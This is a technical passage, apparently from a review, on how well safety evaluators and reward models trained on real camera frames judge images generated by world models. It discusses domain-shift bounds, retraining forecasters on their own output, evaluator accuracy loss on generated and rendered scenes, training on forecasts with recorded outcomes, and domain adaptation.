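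To prove the bound, let v* be the evaluator that achieves λ. On forecasts, v can be wrong only where v* is wrong or where v and v* disagree. They disagree on forecasts at a rate at most ½d higher than on camera frames. On camera frames, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_real(v) + ε_real(v*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

Developers can estimate the divergence without labels, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful. If all the forecasts are blurred, all the camera frames are sharp, and the class contains two evaluators that agree on every sharp image and disagree on every blurred one, then ½d = 1. The bound then allows an error rate above 100%, so it can't guarantee that the evaluator works on blurred images, although it may still work.

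The term λ reflects concept shift. Suppose half of the camera frames show an upright pole that is safe, while 20% of the forecasts show the same image because the world model averaged two possible falls. If the labels are actual outcomes, a monitor that calls this image safe is wrong on 20% of the forecasts, and one that calls it unsafe is wrong on half of the camera frames, so λ is at least 0.2. A method that makes forecasts resemble camera frames can therefore shrink d while leaving λ large, and measuring λ requires labelled forecasts.

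### Training forecasters on their own output

Bardhan and colleagues try to reduce the distortion in the world model itself rather than correct the evaluator. Their method, PersistWorld, continues training the existing Ctrl-World model on histories that the model itself generated.

Each training round starts from one recorded observation. The model generates between zero and nine clips, feeding each back into its buffer, so the errors in the buffer range from none to severe. It then generates 16 continuations from that buffer. The method scores each continuation against the recorded frames for the same moments, using PSNR and two other measures of visual similarity, and turns the score into a weight r between 0 (poor for its group) and 1 (good).

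The update compares the current model's prediction, x̂, with that of a reference copy, x̂_old. For a generated continuation x₀, training minimises

r ‖(1 − β) x̂_old + β x̂ − x₀‖² + (1 − r) ‖(1 + β) x̂_old − β x̂ − x₀‖²,

where β controls the size of the change. When r = 1, only the first term counts, and it pulls the model's prediction towards the continuation. When r = 0, only the second counts, and it pushes the prediction away.

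Bardhan and colleagues compared the two models on forecasts about 11 seconds long, each made of 14 consecutive clips. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look, so lower scores are better.

| Measure | Ctrl-World | PersistWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, external cameras | 23.02 | 24.42 |
| PSNR, wrist camera | 17.80 | 19.39 |
| PSNR, handled objects only, external cameras | 22.25 | 23.60 |
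| LPIPS, external cameras | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| LPIPS, wrist camera | 0.310 | 0.277 |

PersistWorld did better on about 98% of the individual test runs, and human raters preferred its videos in 174 of 217 comparisons. The improvement on handled objects matters most for safety, because a model can raise its overall score just by keeping the background still. The method sometimes also corrects what the forecast shows. In a test with a model of a different robot, the original model lost a saucepan from the scene, which is the kind of erasure that causes concept shift, while the retrained model kept it.

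Most of the benefit may come from the corrupted histories rather than the reward scheme. In a separate comparison over 10 clips, a version trained on its own histories to reproduce the recorded frames, without the reward scheme, scored 25.35 on the external cameras, against 25.52 for the full method. That difference of 0.17 is small compared with the 1.4-decibel gain in the main test.

PersistWorld slows the decline in image quality, but quality still falls as the forecast gets longer. The scores don't enforce physical laws, and they require a recorded future to compare with, so they can't guide training on actions that nobody has carried out.

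### Realistic forecasts that are wrong

A more realistic forecast can still misrepresent the outcome. Bardhan and colleagues ran three robot policies on three tasks in two world models, Ctrl-World and PersistWorld, and on a real robot. The correlation between predicted and real task progress rose from 0.796 with Ctrl-World to 0.822 with PersistWorld, a small difference given nine policy-task pairs with five real runs each. Both models tended to make the tasks look easier than they were.

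Good motion is also weak evidence of success. In *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, annotators rated 210 videos from one large model. They rated motion quality as good or excellent in 60.4% of the videos, but overall sense in only 20.9%. In some videos with excellent motion, the robot moved smoothly but failed the task because it never approached its target. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that a model can be visually accurate but physically wrong.

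Greater realism can increase the number of missed dangers. In a hypothetical set of 100 unsafe futures, a crude forecaster draws 60 as clearly unsafe, 10 as clearly safe and 30 as garbled images. A better one draws 80 as clearly unsafe and 20 as clearly safe. If the evaluator labels every garbled image unsafe, switching to the better forecaster raises the number of missed dangers from 10 to 20. If it labels them all safe, the number falls from 40 to 20. The benefit of realism therefore depends on how the evaluator labeled the garbled images, and on how many of them the better forecaster draws correctly rather than just clearly.

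Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can correct the content too. They trained a vision-language model on their annotations of visible defects, then used its scores to retrain their world model on altered actions. Interaction defects fell from 48% to 6%, while PSNR on recorded runs hardly changed (22.7 to 23.1). In a separate test on simulated tasks, success rates in the retrained model's videos differed from those in the simulator by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model, which often showed failed grasps as successes.

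The defect scores still depend on what the images show. Li and colleagues warn that when something blocks the camera's view, their method may reward an interaction that looks right but is physically wrong.

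## How much accuracy evaluators lose on generated images

In their 2025 experiments, Mao and colleagues measured how much accuracy an image evaluator loses on forecast images. They tested it on the racing car, the cart pole and their small physical car, the donkey car, which counts as safe while it stays in the right-hand lane. Each system had three test sets. The normal set contained ordinary images like those in the training data. The shifted set contained 500 strongly distorted forecasts, which the researchers labelled by hand. The mixed set contained 500 randomly selected forecasts, some strongly distorted and some close to the training images, in proportions that differed between the systems.

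| System | Measure | Normal | Mixed | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | F1 score | 99.56% | 78.23% | 63.94% |
| Racing car | False positive rate | 0.42% | 23.53% | 52.78% |
| Cart pole | F1 score | 99.66% | 91.05% | 67.21% |
| Cart pole | False positive rate | 0.53% | 9.88% | 21.51% |
| Donkey car | F1 score | 96.20% | 94.43% | 93.03% |
| Donkey car | False positive rate | 2.69% | 6.05% | 18.25% |

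The evaluator missed about 1 in 240 unsafe cases on the racing car's normal images, but slightly more than half on the shifted images. Evaluators that judge latent states or adapt during use missed fewer unsafe cases on all three shifted sets.

The losses on the shifted sets are not averages, because these sets contain only strongly distorted forecasts. The mixed sets give a rough idea of how common such forecasts are. If mildly distorted forecasts cause no more errors than normal images, then the racing car's false positive rates imply that strongly distorted forecasts make up

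(23.53 − 0.42) / (52.78 − 0.42) ≈ 44%

of the unsafe images in its mixed set. The same calculation gives 45% for the cart pole and 22% for the donkey car. If mild distortion also causes errors, the true shares are lower. They probably depend on the horizon too, but Mao and colleagues give one score for each set, not one for each horizon.

On the donkey car, the F1 score falls by only 3 percentage points, while the false positive rate (the share of unsafe images labeled safe) rises almost sevenfold. This can happen when most of the images are safe. In a hypothetical set of 400 safe and 100 unsafe images, the evaluator's scores correspond to about 27 false alarms and 3 missed dangers on normal images, and about 36 false alarms and 18 missed dangers on shifted images. F1 changes little because the evaluator still labels more than 360 safe images correctly.

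The donkey car's shifted set must contain more safe images than unsafe ones. If it had equal numbers of each, a false positive rate of 18.25% would limit F1 to 91.6%, and an F1 of 93.03% requires at least 55% safe images. F1 depends on the share of safe images and the false positive rate doesn't, so the false positive rate is better for comparing test sets. The set has at most 225 unsafe images, so the false positive rate has a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points, but that is much smaller than the increase in the rate.

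The hand labels are presumably based on what the images show, so these figures leave out errors from forecasts that clearly show the wrong outcome. They also don't isolate the effect of distortion, because the normal and shifted sets show different scenes. For example, if the forecasts show the car near the edge of the track more often, they would be harder to classify even without distortion.

### The same street, photographed and rendered

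A cleaner test compares a real image with a generated image of the same moment. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) did this with neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that learn a scene from photographs and render it from other camera positions. They trained the networks on driving recordings, held back some images, and used the networks to render the same views. This involves no forecasting, so the labels for the real images also apply to the renderings, except where the network has lost or deformed an object.

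The researchers then ran three object detectors and a road-mapping model on both versions of 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain. All four models had been trained only on real images. The table gives their mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses objects or detects objects that aren't there.

| Model | Task | Real images | Renderings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
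| FCOS3D | Detecting objects | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% |
| PETR | Detecting objects | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% |
| BEVFormer | Detecting objects | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% |
| MapTRv2 | Mapping the road | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% |

PETR and BEVFormer were equally good on real images, but PETR lost twice as much accuracy on the renderings. A developer who compared them only on real images would not have seen this difference. Lindström and colleagues found that the loss came mainly from missed and false detections, while the models located the objects they did detect about as accurately as on real images. For a safety monitor, missing a car is more dangerous than a false detection, but mean average precision combines the two errors.

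They also compared each detector's output on the two versions directly, without using the labels. On this agreement score, where 100 means identical detections, FCOS3D reached 46, PETR 55 and BEVFormer 77. For BEVFormer, they checked which image quality measures best predicted agreement. LPIPS and FID both did better than measures based on pixel differences. Both use a neural network's features, but FID compares two whole collections of images, so it doesn't need a matching real image for each generated one. A developer could therefore use FID on forecasts of actions that nobody has carried out, although it can't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

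The researchers also rendered views as if the car had moved sideways, and tested models they had already retrained to cope better with renderings. The mapping model's score fell from 59.2 at the original position to 51.5 after a shift of 1 metre and 39.6 after 2 metres. In one example, the car should have been straddling the left edge of the road, but the model drew the edge further out, with the car inside it. This resembles the racing-car evaluator's dangerous error of labelling a car as safe when it has left the track.

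Poor rendering may not be the main cause. When Lindström and colleagues rotated the view, the images looked no worse to them, but the mapping score fell from 56.8 to 19.3 at 30 degrees. They suspect that the model's training data contained too few cars at such angles. Dangerous positions are also rare in ordinary driving data, so an evaluator may have to judge a distorted image of an unfamiliar situation. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of distortion from that of unfamiliarity.

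### Predicted street scenes

Years earlier, research on street video had found a similar problem with forecasts. In *Predicting Deeper into the Future of Semantic Segmentation*, Luc, Neverova and colleagues (2017) tried to predict where the road, cars and people would be 0.18 seconds later. One of their methods forecast the next image and then applied an existing segmentation network to it, which assigned each pixel to a category such as road or car. They scored the result by intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the categories. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area the two cover together.

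| Image given to the segmentation network | IoU, all categories | IoU, moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| Real future frame | 68.8 | 64.7 |
| Last camera frame, unchanged | 49.4 | 43.4 |
| Forecast frame | 23.0 | 12.8 |

The forecast frame was closer to the real future frame than the last camera frame was, with a PSNR of 24.0 decibels against 20.6, but the segmentation network scored less than half as high on the forecast frame as on the last camera frame. The last camera frame shows every moving object in an outdated position, which lowered the network's score by about 19 points. The forecast frame lowered it by 46 points, and outdated positions are unlikely to explain the larger drop. Luc and colleagues suspect that artefacts in the forecast frames degraded the network's output.

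Models trained to forecast the segmentation directly, without an image in between, scored up to 59.4. Simply shifting the last segmentation along the estimated motion did almost as well, at 59.0. The trained models' lead was larger half a second ahead, at 47.8 against 44.3. Both methods scored much higher than segmenting forecast images in this experiment.

*Predicting Future Instance Segmentation by Forecasting Convolutional Features* (2018) provides evidence of how much accuracy is lost because of the evaluator. It tested Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines each object separately, and counted an outline as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. On forecast frames, the network's average precision was 6.9%, compared with 24.1% for reusing the last frame's result. After the network was retrained on blurry forecast frames, it scored 19.2%. The forecasting method hadn't changed,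 so the frames must have contained information that the original network couldn't use.

Those image forecasters are now old and produced very blurry frames. In *Advancing Semantic Future Prediction through Multimodal Visual Sequence Transformers*, Karypidis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with recent driving world models based on diffusion, which generate images by removing noise in steps. They again found that generating frames and then segmenting them was less effective. *DINO-Foresight* (2024) includes a similar comparison with Vista, a diffusion model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 1,740 hours of driving video. The same perception networks process Vista's frames, the real future frames and copies of the last camera frame, so differences in score come from the images.

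*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses generated driving video to test several perception networks trained on real data. It reports that even visually appealing videos can reduce detection or segmentation accuracy by 30 to 50%, so sharper images have not removed the problem. However, this loss includes errors caused by objects that the world model drew badly or in the wrong place.

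Liang and colleagues treat the lower accuracy as a measure of the video's quality. *InstaDrive* (2026) does the same for a driving world model, scoring its generated video with a detector trained beforehand on the grounds that perception performance "directly reflects the accuracy of object localization". The NeRF results are evidence against this assumption. PETR and BEVFormer lost very different amounts of accuracy on the same renderings, so a world model's score in such a test depends partly on which detector the researchers choose.

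### Filters for unsafe content

Image filters on websites check for a different kind of safety, looking for content such as violence, nudity or hate symbols. But they face a similar change from photographs to generated images. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 5,815 real images from a large web dataset and 7,117 AI-generated ones from an online gallery. They labelled each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, using the last label mainly for images that nobody could judge, for example because of blur.

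The "not applicable" label went to 29% of the AI-generated images but only 13% of the real ones. Qu and colleagues left these images out of their tests, so their scores cover only images with a clear label. A robot's safety monitor can't leave out unclear forecasts, because it has to decide whether to raise an alarm.

The filters' F1 scores are mixed. Here "unsafe" is the positive class, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Mao and colleagues.

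| Filter | Content | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16 | Violent | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16 | Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |

MultiHeaded was trained only on AI-generated images and does better on them, which suggests that the loss depends on how far the test images are from the training data, and not on AI-generated images being harder in general. Q16 is a partial exception, because it was trained on real images but does much better on shocking content when the images are AI-generated. The real and AI-generated collections contain different pictures, so the AI-generated ones in this category may be easier to recognise.

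To keep the content fixed, Qu and colleagues took real unsafe images that three filters had classified correctly and used an image generator to repaint them as oil paintings, at six strengths. They also arranged images into grids, another common format in the AI-generated collection. Removing examples whose content had changed left 17 originals and 153 variations. The filters generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger and the grids larger. Some decline was inevitable because the filters had classified every original correctly, but that alone wouldn't explain why stronger changes caused more errors.

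Correct verdicts on generated images may also be easier to overturn. Qu and colleagues made tiny changes to images that the filters had classified correctly. Random noise changed almost no verdicts. When they used a simple attack to calculate changes of the same maximum size that would mislead the filter, Q16 kept 50% of its correct verdicts on real images but only 31% on AI-generated ones. Most of the other filters they attacked were also weaker on AI-generated images. A planner's search could find similar weaknesses by accident, although it controls only the actions, not individual pixels.

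### What nobody has measured for current video models

In most of these comparisons, evaluators trained on real images did worse on generated ones, but the results don't give a typical accuracy loss that developers could apply to a new system. The hand-labelled forecasts test how accurately the evaluator assesses a picture, while the tests on predicted street scenes also penalise objects predicted in the wrong place. The loss also varies widely between evaluators, even on identical images.

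None of these studies measures how often a safety evaluator labels a dangerous scene safe in video from a current world model. Mao and colleagues measured how often evaluators make this error, but on images of simple scenes with only 4,096 pixels. The WorldLens benchmark covers newer driving models, but its perception tests concern objects, roads and scene layout. Their results don't show how often an evaluator would miss a danger, because a detector can miss many distant cars and still detect the one that matters for safety.

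Liang and colleagues also collected human ratings of how safely the traffic in generated videos behaves, but these don't supply the missing labels. Both sudden collisions and unrealistic crossings get low ratings on their scale, so a low rating could mean that a video shows something dangerous or something implausible, and a safety evaluator has to tell these apart.

A better test would label a random sample of forecasts at each horizon as safe, unsafe or unclear, based on what each image shows. It would include the real and redrawn frames from the same moments for comparison. It would also need many unsafe images, since measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 of them, almost as many as each shifted set contains with safe and unsafe images combined.

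## Training the evaluator on forecast images

The easiest way to prepare an evaluator for distorted forecasts is to distort its training images. In 2023, Mao and colleagues randomly changed the brightness of recorded frames during training, inverted some, and added Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The method needed no forecasts, and each altered frame kept its original label.

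Inverting half of the training frames prevents the evaluator from relying on the shortcut described earlier, of treating a dark surface as "safe". The track is then dark in one half of the frames and the grass is dark in the other, so shade alone no longer predicts the label. The evaluator has to compare the surface around the car with the rest of the frame, which gives the right answer in both halves.

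For the racing car, Mao and colleagues also wrote an evaluator by hand. The game always draws the car in the same place, so the rule crops the area around it and averages the pixel values to tell whether the car is on track or grass. Because forecasts can be inverted, the rule also uses the median pixel value of the whole frame to determine whether the track is darker or lighter than its background. Suppose that track pixels have a value of 0.4, grass pixels have a value of 0.7, and grass covers most of the frame. The median is then 0.7, and a crop average near 0.4 means that the car is on the track. Inversion changes the track value to 0.6 and the grass value to 0.3. The median drops to 0.3, so the rule treats the track as lighter than the grass, and a crop average near 0.6 now means that the car is on the track.

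This rule can work even if the forecast smears or erases the car, because it checks only the ground. But it needs the car to stay in a fixed position and the two surfaces to have clearly different shades, so it wouldn't transfer to a street scene.

Both evaluators depend on the developer knowing the distortions in advance and on the distortions leaving the label unchanged. Neither condition holds when the forecaster changes the content of the scene. A developer could imitate such changes, for example by erasing obstacles from recorded frames and keeping the label "unsafe". But these edited frames would look the same as real frames of a clear path, which are labeled "safe". The right proportion of each in the training set depends on how often the forecaster erases obstacles, which the developer can learn only from its forecasts.

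Mao and colleagues also tried adjusting the decoder to the evaluator. An optional term in the autoencoder's loss passes each redrawn frame through the evaluator and penalises verdicts that disagree with the recorded label. They gave this term a weight of 4,096, the number of pixels in a frame, so a wrong verdict adds far more to the loss than a slight error in brightness. The redrawn frames come from real ones, so they have correct labels but none of the forecaster's errors.

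### Recorded outcomes as labels

Training on real forecasts removes the need to guess the distortions. The label for each forecast comes from the recorded outcome, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Take a series of frames from a recorded run, ending at time t, along with any actions that the forecaster needs.
2. Run the forecaster, with its parameters frozen, to produce the forecast image ŷₜ₊ₖ.
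3. Look up whether the real system was safe at time t + k, and attach that label to the forecast image.
4. Repeat this across the recordings and train the evaluator on the resulting pairs.

The forecaster should not be trained on the same recordings, because it will probably forecast familiar runs better than the new ones it is given in use. The 2023 datasets already had the right form, since each series of frames was paired with the safety label from k steps later. Mao and colleagues collected 240,000 training samples for the racing car and used them to train monolithic predictors.

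With enough data, an evaluator that minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, approaches

v(ŷ) = P(φ(xₜ₊ₖ) = 1 | ŷₜ₊ₖ = ŷ).

An evaluator trained on forecast images learns how often the real system was safe after the forecaster produced a given image. This relation between image and outcome can differ from the one for camera frames. In the earlier example of a world model that erases obstacles, the evaluator would give a forecast image of a clear path a 97.3% chance of safety instead of 100%.

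Training the evaluator on forecast images can correct a consistent error, as the cart pole shows. Suppose a forecaster always draws poles near the 6-degree limit 2 degrees too upright. A pole leaning 7 degrees is unsafe but appears to lean 5 degrees, so an evaluator that reads the image perfectly calls it safe. It makes the same mistake for every true lean between 6 and 8 degrees. In the training pairs, drawn leans below 4 degrees come from safe poles and those above 4 degrees from unsafe ones. An evaluator trained on these pairs learns a limit of 4 degrees and makes no mistakes, although the forecaster is as inaccurate as before.

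This correction causes a problem if a person checks the alarms, because the verdict does not match the forecast image. An operator who sees a pole leaning 5 degrees, which is within the limit, may dismiss a correct warning.

### Talvitie's reward models

In 2018, Talvitie developed the theory of this method for rewards instead of safety labels and called it hallucinated training. Hallucinated training starts the real game and the world model from the same screen and runs the same actions in both. After t steps, the game shows screen sₜ and the world model shows screen zₜ, which may be malformed. The reward model then learns to predict the game's reward from zₜ, instead of from sₜ as in ordinary training. In the ship game described earlier, the training data pairs the malformed explosion with 20 points whenever the real shot hit the middle of a target.

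Let ε be the average difference between the total reward expected in the model and the total in the game, over T steps of the same actions. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. If R is the game's reward and R̂ is the learned reward function, then

ε ≤ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The proof compares the two totals step by step. Their difference is the sum of the differences at each step, and the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values.

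The right-hand side is the error that hallucinated training tries to reduce, and it has no separate term for how accurate the model's screens are. The conventional bound adds the reward error on real screens to

2M Σₜ γᵗ P(the model draws the wrong next screen),

where M is the largest possible reward and the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. Talvitie proves that the new bound is never larger than this, since it counts the actual reward error on a wrong screen instead of assuming the worst.

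The bound requires a deterministic game and a "blind" policy, which ignores the current screen. If the actions depended on the screen, the game and the model could soon receive different actions, and their rewards would no longer be comparable. Replaying recorded actions ensures that both receive the same ones. However, Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the real state determines the actions, training may miss combinations of state and action that the policy would reach inside the model.

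A small reward error doesn't guarantee a good plan. In Talvitie's analysis, the planner's performance loss can be up to 4/(1 − γ) times ε, plus an error from the planning method itself. The experiments use γ = 0.9, which makes the multiplier 40.

The full algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it picks starting points, half of them from situations that the current plan leads to, and runs actions from the blind policy in the game and the model. It then retrains both the world model and the reward model and makes a new plan. Talvitie proves that this eventually produces a good policy under four conditions:

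- The exploration data covers the situations that a good policy would meet.
- The planning method adds little error of its own.
- The average error of each learning method approaches that of the best fixed model available to it.
- Some available reward function is accurate on the screens that the world model produces.

The world model does not have to be accurate. But the algorithm may not find the best combination of world model and reward function, because it trains the world model without considering the effect on reward prediction.

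### When the perfect reward function fails

Talvitie tested three reward functions in the ship game. The first was a hand-written "perfect" function that detects the correct explosions at the three target positions. The second was learned from the game's screens, and the third from the world model's screens. To choose each move, the planner simulated 50 random continuations of 20 steps for every possible action and picked the action with the highest average reward. Each round used 500 training runs, and Talvitie averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

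The clearest result comes from the version with 7 × 5 patches, where the world model produces malformed explosions. Talvitie trained this model to recover from its mistakes by having it predict the game's next screen from its own flawed one. The planner still failed with the perfect reward function, and it did poorly with the function learned from the game's screens. With the function learned from the model's screens, it did about as well as it would have with a perfect world model.

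The perfect function failed because it gives points only for explosions that occur in the real game. In the simulated runs, hits produced malformed explosions that earned no points, but the function still subtracted a point for every shot.

In another version, the middle of each target moved from side to side. The world model's input was a single screen, which didn't show which way the middle was moving. Both learned reward functions did better than the perfect one, and the one from hallucinated training did best. But hallucinated training couldn't fully make up for a poor world model. When Talvitie trained the world model in the ordinary way, errors spread until the simulated runs were almost useless, and hallucinated reward training only made the planner better than random play.

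Learned reward functions can also outperform the perfect one when the world model can predict every pixel. In the original game with a 7 × 7 patch, training the world model on its own output made it slightly less accurate, and both learned functions then did better than the perfect one. The function learned from real screens had never trained on the flawed screens the model predicted, so Talvitie considers its good results on them a coincidence.

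These experiments use one small game, where flaws in the forecast images leave recognisable traces, such as the malformed explosion. The clean upright pole in the earlier example of averaged futures had no such trace.

### Random errors

Training on forecast images can correct errors that always go in the same direction, but random errors act as noise in the labels. Suppose the forecaster draws the pole either 2 degrees too upright or 2 degrees too far over, with equal probability, and all true leans near the 6-degree limit are equally common. A drawn lean of 5 degrees then comes from a true lean of either 3 or 7 degrees, so half of these images are labeled "safe" and half "unsafe". The same split occurs for every drawn lean between 4 and 8 degrees.

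Training can teach the evaluator to give a probability of 0.5 in that range, where a picture-reader would give a confident verdict, but it can't remove this uncertainty. The developer can then set the alarm at 4 degrees, which catches every unsafe pole but causes false alarms for half the poles with true leans between 2 and 6 degrees.

If the environment is random, a valid forecast can also show a different outcome from the recorded run, as described earlier. Talvitie's 2017 paper uses a coin flip to prove that even a perfect model can have a non-zero error in such an environment.

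Labels from recorded runs can make a good sampling forecaster less useful to a safety evaluator. Suppose that in half of the recordings the pole is certain to stay upright, and in the other half it is equally likely to end upright or at 8 degrees. A perfect sampling forecaster draws an upright pole in 75% of all cases. The forecast and the real pole are both upright in 62.5% of all cases, so the evaluator learns an 83% chance of safety for an image of an upright pole (62.5/75). For an image of a pole at 8 degrees, it learns 50%.

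These probabilities are correct for a monitor that makes one forecast and has no other input. But a monitor can make many forecasts from the same moment and average the verdicts.

| Starting situation | True chance of safety | Average from a picture-reader | Average from the trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay upright | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Equally likely to stay upright or fall | 50% | 50% | 67% |

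In both situations, the picture-reader is exactly right and the trained evaluator is wrong. Recorded outcomes are therefore more useful for correcting a flawed forecaster than for judging samples from an accurate one.

A developer could also train the world model itself to produce accurate rewards or values, and Talvitie sees the bound as support for this approach. MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games, uses a loss that compares the model's predicted values with true values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that such losses, as normally used, don't always recover the correct model and value function. They propose corrections and find that deterministic models can be enough to predict values accurately, but calibrated models of random outcomes still have an advantage.

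### Results from recent world models

Many recent systems still train their reward models on recorded data and then apply them to forecasts. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) does this with an ensemble of reward predictors and a diffusion world model. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses success classifiers that are trained on demonstrations and kept frozen while they score imagined latent states. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) instead has the video model generate a reward along with each frame, so it doesn't need a separate evaluator to infer the reward from the image.

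Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) directly tested training on forecasts in *Perception into Imagination*. Their agents move through simulated mazes to reach targets that are often out of view. Starting from recorded moments, the world model predicts the next 15 steps using the recorded actions, without receiving new images. An additional loss trains the reward model to predict the recorded reward at each of these steps and leaves the rest of the world model unchanged. The reward model also continues its ordinary training on states that include the real observations.

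The table shows the average total reward the agents earned. In the last column, the reward model also received the remembered position of the target, updated as the agent moved.

| Task | Ordinary reward training | With training on forecasts | With training on forecasts and the target's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Maze, 9 × 9 | 19.12 | 19.69 | 25.20 |
| Memory Maze, 13 × 13 | 23.37 | 18.98 | 30.37 |
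| MiniWorld, 9 × 9 | 18.09 | 20.83 | 21.83 |

Training on forecasts alone helped in MiniWorld, made no clear difference in the smaller Memory Maze, and hurt in the larger one, where the reward fell in all six pairs of training runs. The forecast states may have lacked information about the target, which would make the recorded rewards partly unpredictable from those states, like the labels in the pole example. In the smaller Memory Maze, a score for how strongly the model anticipated reward at remembered targets rose from 0.154 to 0.587 when the model received the target's position. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Li, Tian and colleagues did not test a reward model that received the target's position but wasn't trained on forecasts, so the gains in the last column can't be attributed to that training.

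They also had to pair each reward with the memory of the old target, because the target changes as soon as the agent reaches it. If a system resets after a failure, a safety label that is one step late could cause a similar mismatch.

*ContactGuard*, the grasping monitor that learns from forecast latent states and recorded outcomes, is closer to a safety monitor for images. Its forecast runs from half a second before the gripper closes to half a second after, and its evaluator is a logistic regression. Each of the four tasks had about 250 labelled attempts, while the forecaster learned from unlabelled recordings.

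A monolithic predictor could use the same labelled data, since it also predicts a later outcome from past observations and planned actions. The forecast can't add information that those inputs lack. Forecasting may still help because the forecaster has already learned how the scene changes, so the few labelled examples only have to teach the evaluator which results are failures.

The experiments support this. *ContactGuard* compared its evaluator with one that received the current latent state and the planned actions directly. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success.

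| Task | Direct prediction | Evaluator trained on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.875 | 0.960 |
| Box | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 0.898 | 0.904 |

Replacing the direct predictor with larger nonlinear networks didn't close the gap. The scores come from 50 live attempts per task. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds and then completed the grasp anyway, so the outcome could still be labeled. At the chosen alarm thresholds, the monitor missed none of the failed box grasps but 24% of the failed towel grasps.

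This shows that forecasts can help an evaluator when labels are scarce. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from training the evaluator on forecasts, because no baseline was trained on real future latent states and then tested on forecast ones. For images, the closest evidence is the street-scene experiment in the previous section, where retraining on blurry forecasts nearly tripled Mask R-CNN's average precision.

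Other monitors use similar training with different amounts of supervision. *FARM* freezes an existing world model and trains only a detector, which compresses the model's predictive states to 32 numbers. *Foresight* (2026) uses one success or failure label for each entire run. These labels are easier to collect, but they don't mark when a failure became likely, so a forecast from early in a failed run may be labeled a failure even though it depicts nothing wrong.

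### New forecasters, horizons and actions

An evaluator trained on forecasts is fitted to the errors of the forecaster that produced them. The evaluator with the 4-degree limit works only while the forecaster draws the pole 2 degrees too upright. If retraining removes this error, the evaluator raises false alarms for true leans between 4 and 6 degrees. If the error grows to 3 degrees, the evaluator misses true leans between 6 and 7 degrees.

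The error may also change with the horizon, so developers need either a separate evaluator for each horizon or one that takes the horizon k as an input. This weakens one advantage of composite predictors, that they don't need complete retraining for a new horizon. Still, retraining a small evaluator takes less work than retraining the whole predictor.

Weather services have long had a version of this problem. To correct a weather model's regular errors, they use a method called model output statistics, which fits a regression from the model's past forecasts to the weather that followed. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) reports that these corrections often get worse for a time after the weather model changes. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) describes the usual remedy, which is to run the new model from past starting conditions and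 fit the correction again. European and US weather centres produce hundreds of these "reforecasts" every week, which takes a lot of computing.

Robot developers can do the same by running a new forecaster on their stored recordings. They can reuse the existing labels because those describe the real runs. This would take little computing for the racing car's small networks, but far more for a large video model.

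Old forecasts may still be useful for training after the forecasting model changes. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) found that neural networks benefited from longer training records even when the weather model had changed during them. The networks received extra inputs that marked the changes. Keeping old forecasts may work less well for image forecasters, since retraining one could replace blur with an unrelated distortion such as inverted colours.

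New actions are harder to handle because recordings contain outcomes only for the actions somebody took. Talvitie's algorithm gets new outcomes by trying actions in the real game every round, but trying them with a physical car could send it off the track. *ContactGuard* tested how its evaluator responds to other actions by replacing the planned actions in successful grasps with those from failed ones. The predicted chance of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. The evaluator therefore reacts to the proposed actions, but the robot never carried out the substituted ones, so the test doesn't show whether the new predictions were correct.

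## Adapting the evaluator without labels

An evaluator can't learn from the outcomes of actions that nobody has carried out, but generating unlabelled forecasts of those actions takes only computing time. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses such unlabelled data to adjust a classifier trained on one kind of input, the source, so that it works on another kind, the target. Here the source is the labelled camera frames and the target is the forecast images.

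### Matching features during training

An evaluator's early layers turn an image into numbers called features, and its last layers turn those features into a verdict. Some adaptation methods retrain the network to produce similar features for forecasts and camera frames, in the hope that the last layers will then work on both.

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare the features' covariances, which measure how each pair of features varies together. With d features and covariance matrices C_S for the source and C_T for the target, their loss is

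ℓ_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²),

where the numerator is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. A network could reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same features, which would make classification impossible. Sun and Saenko therefore add it to the ordinary classification loss on labelled source images. On a benchmark with 31 categories of office objects and three sources of images, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.1%.

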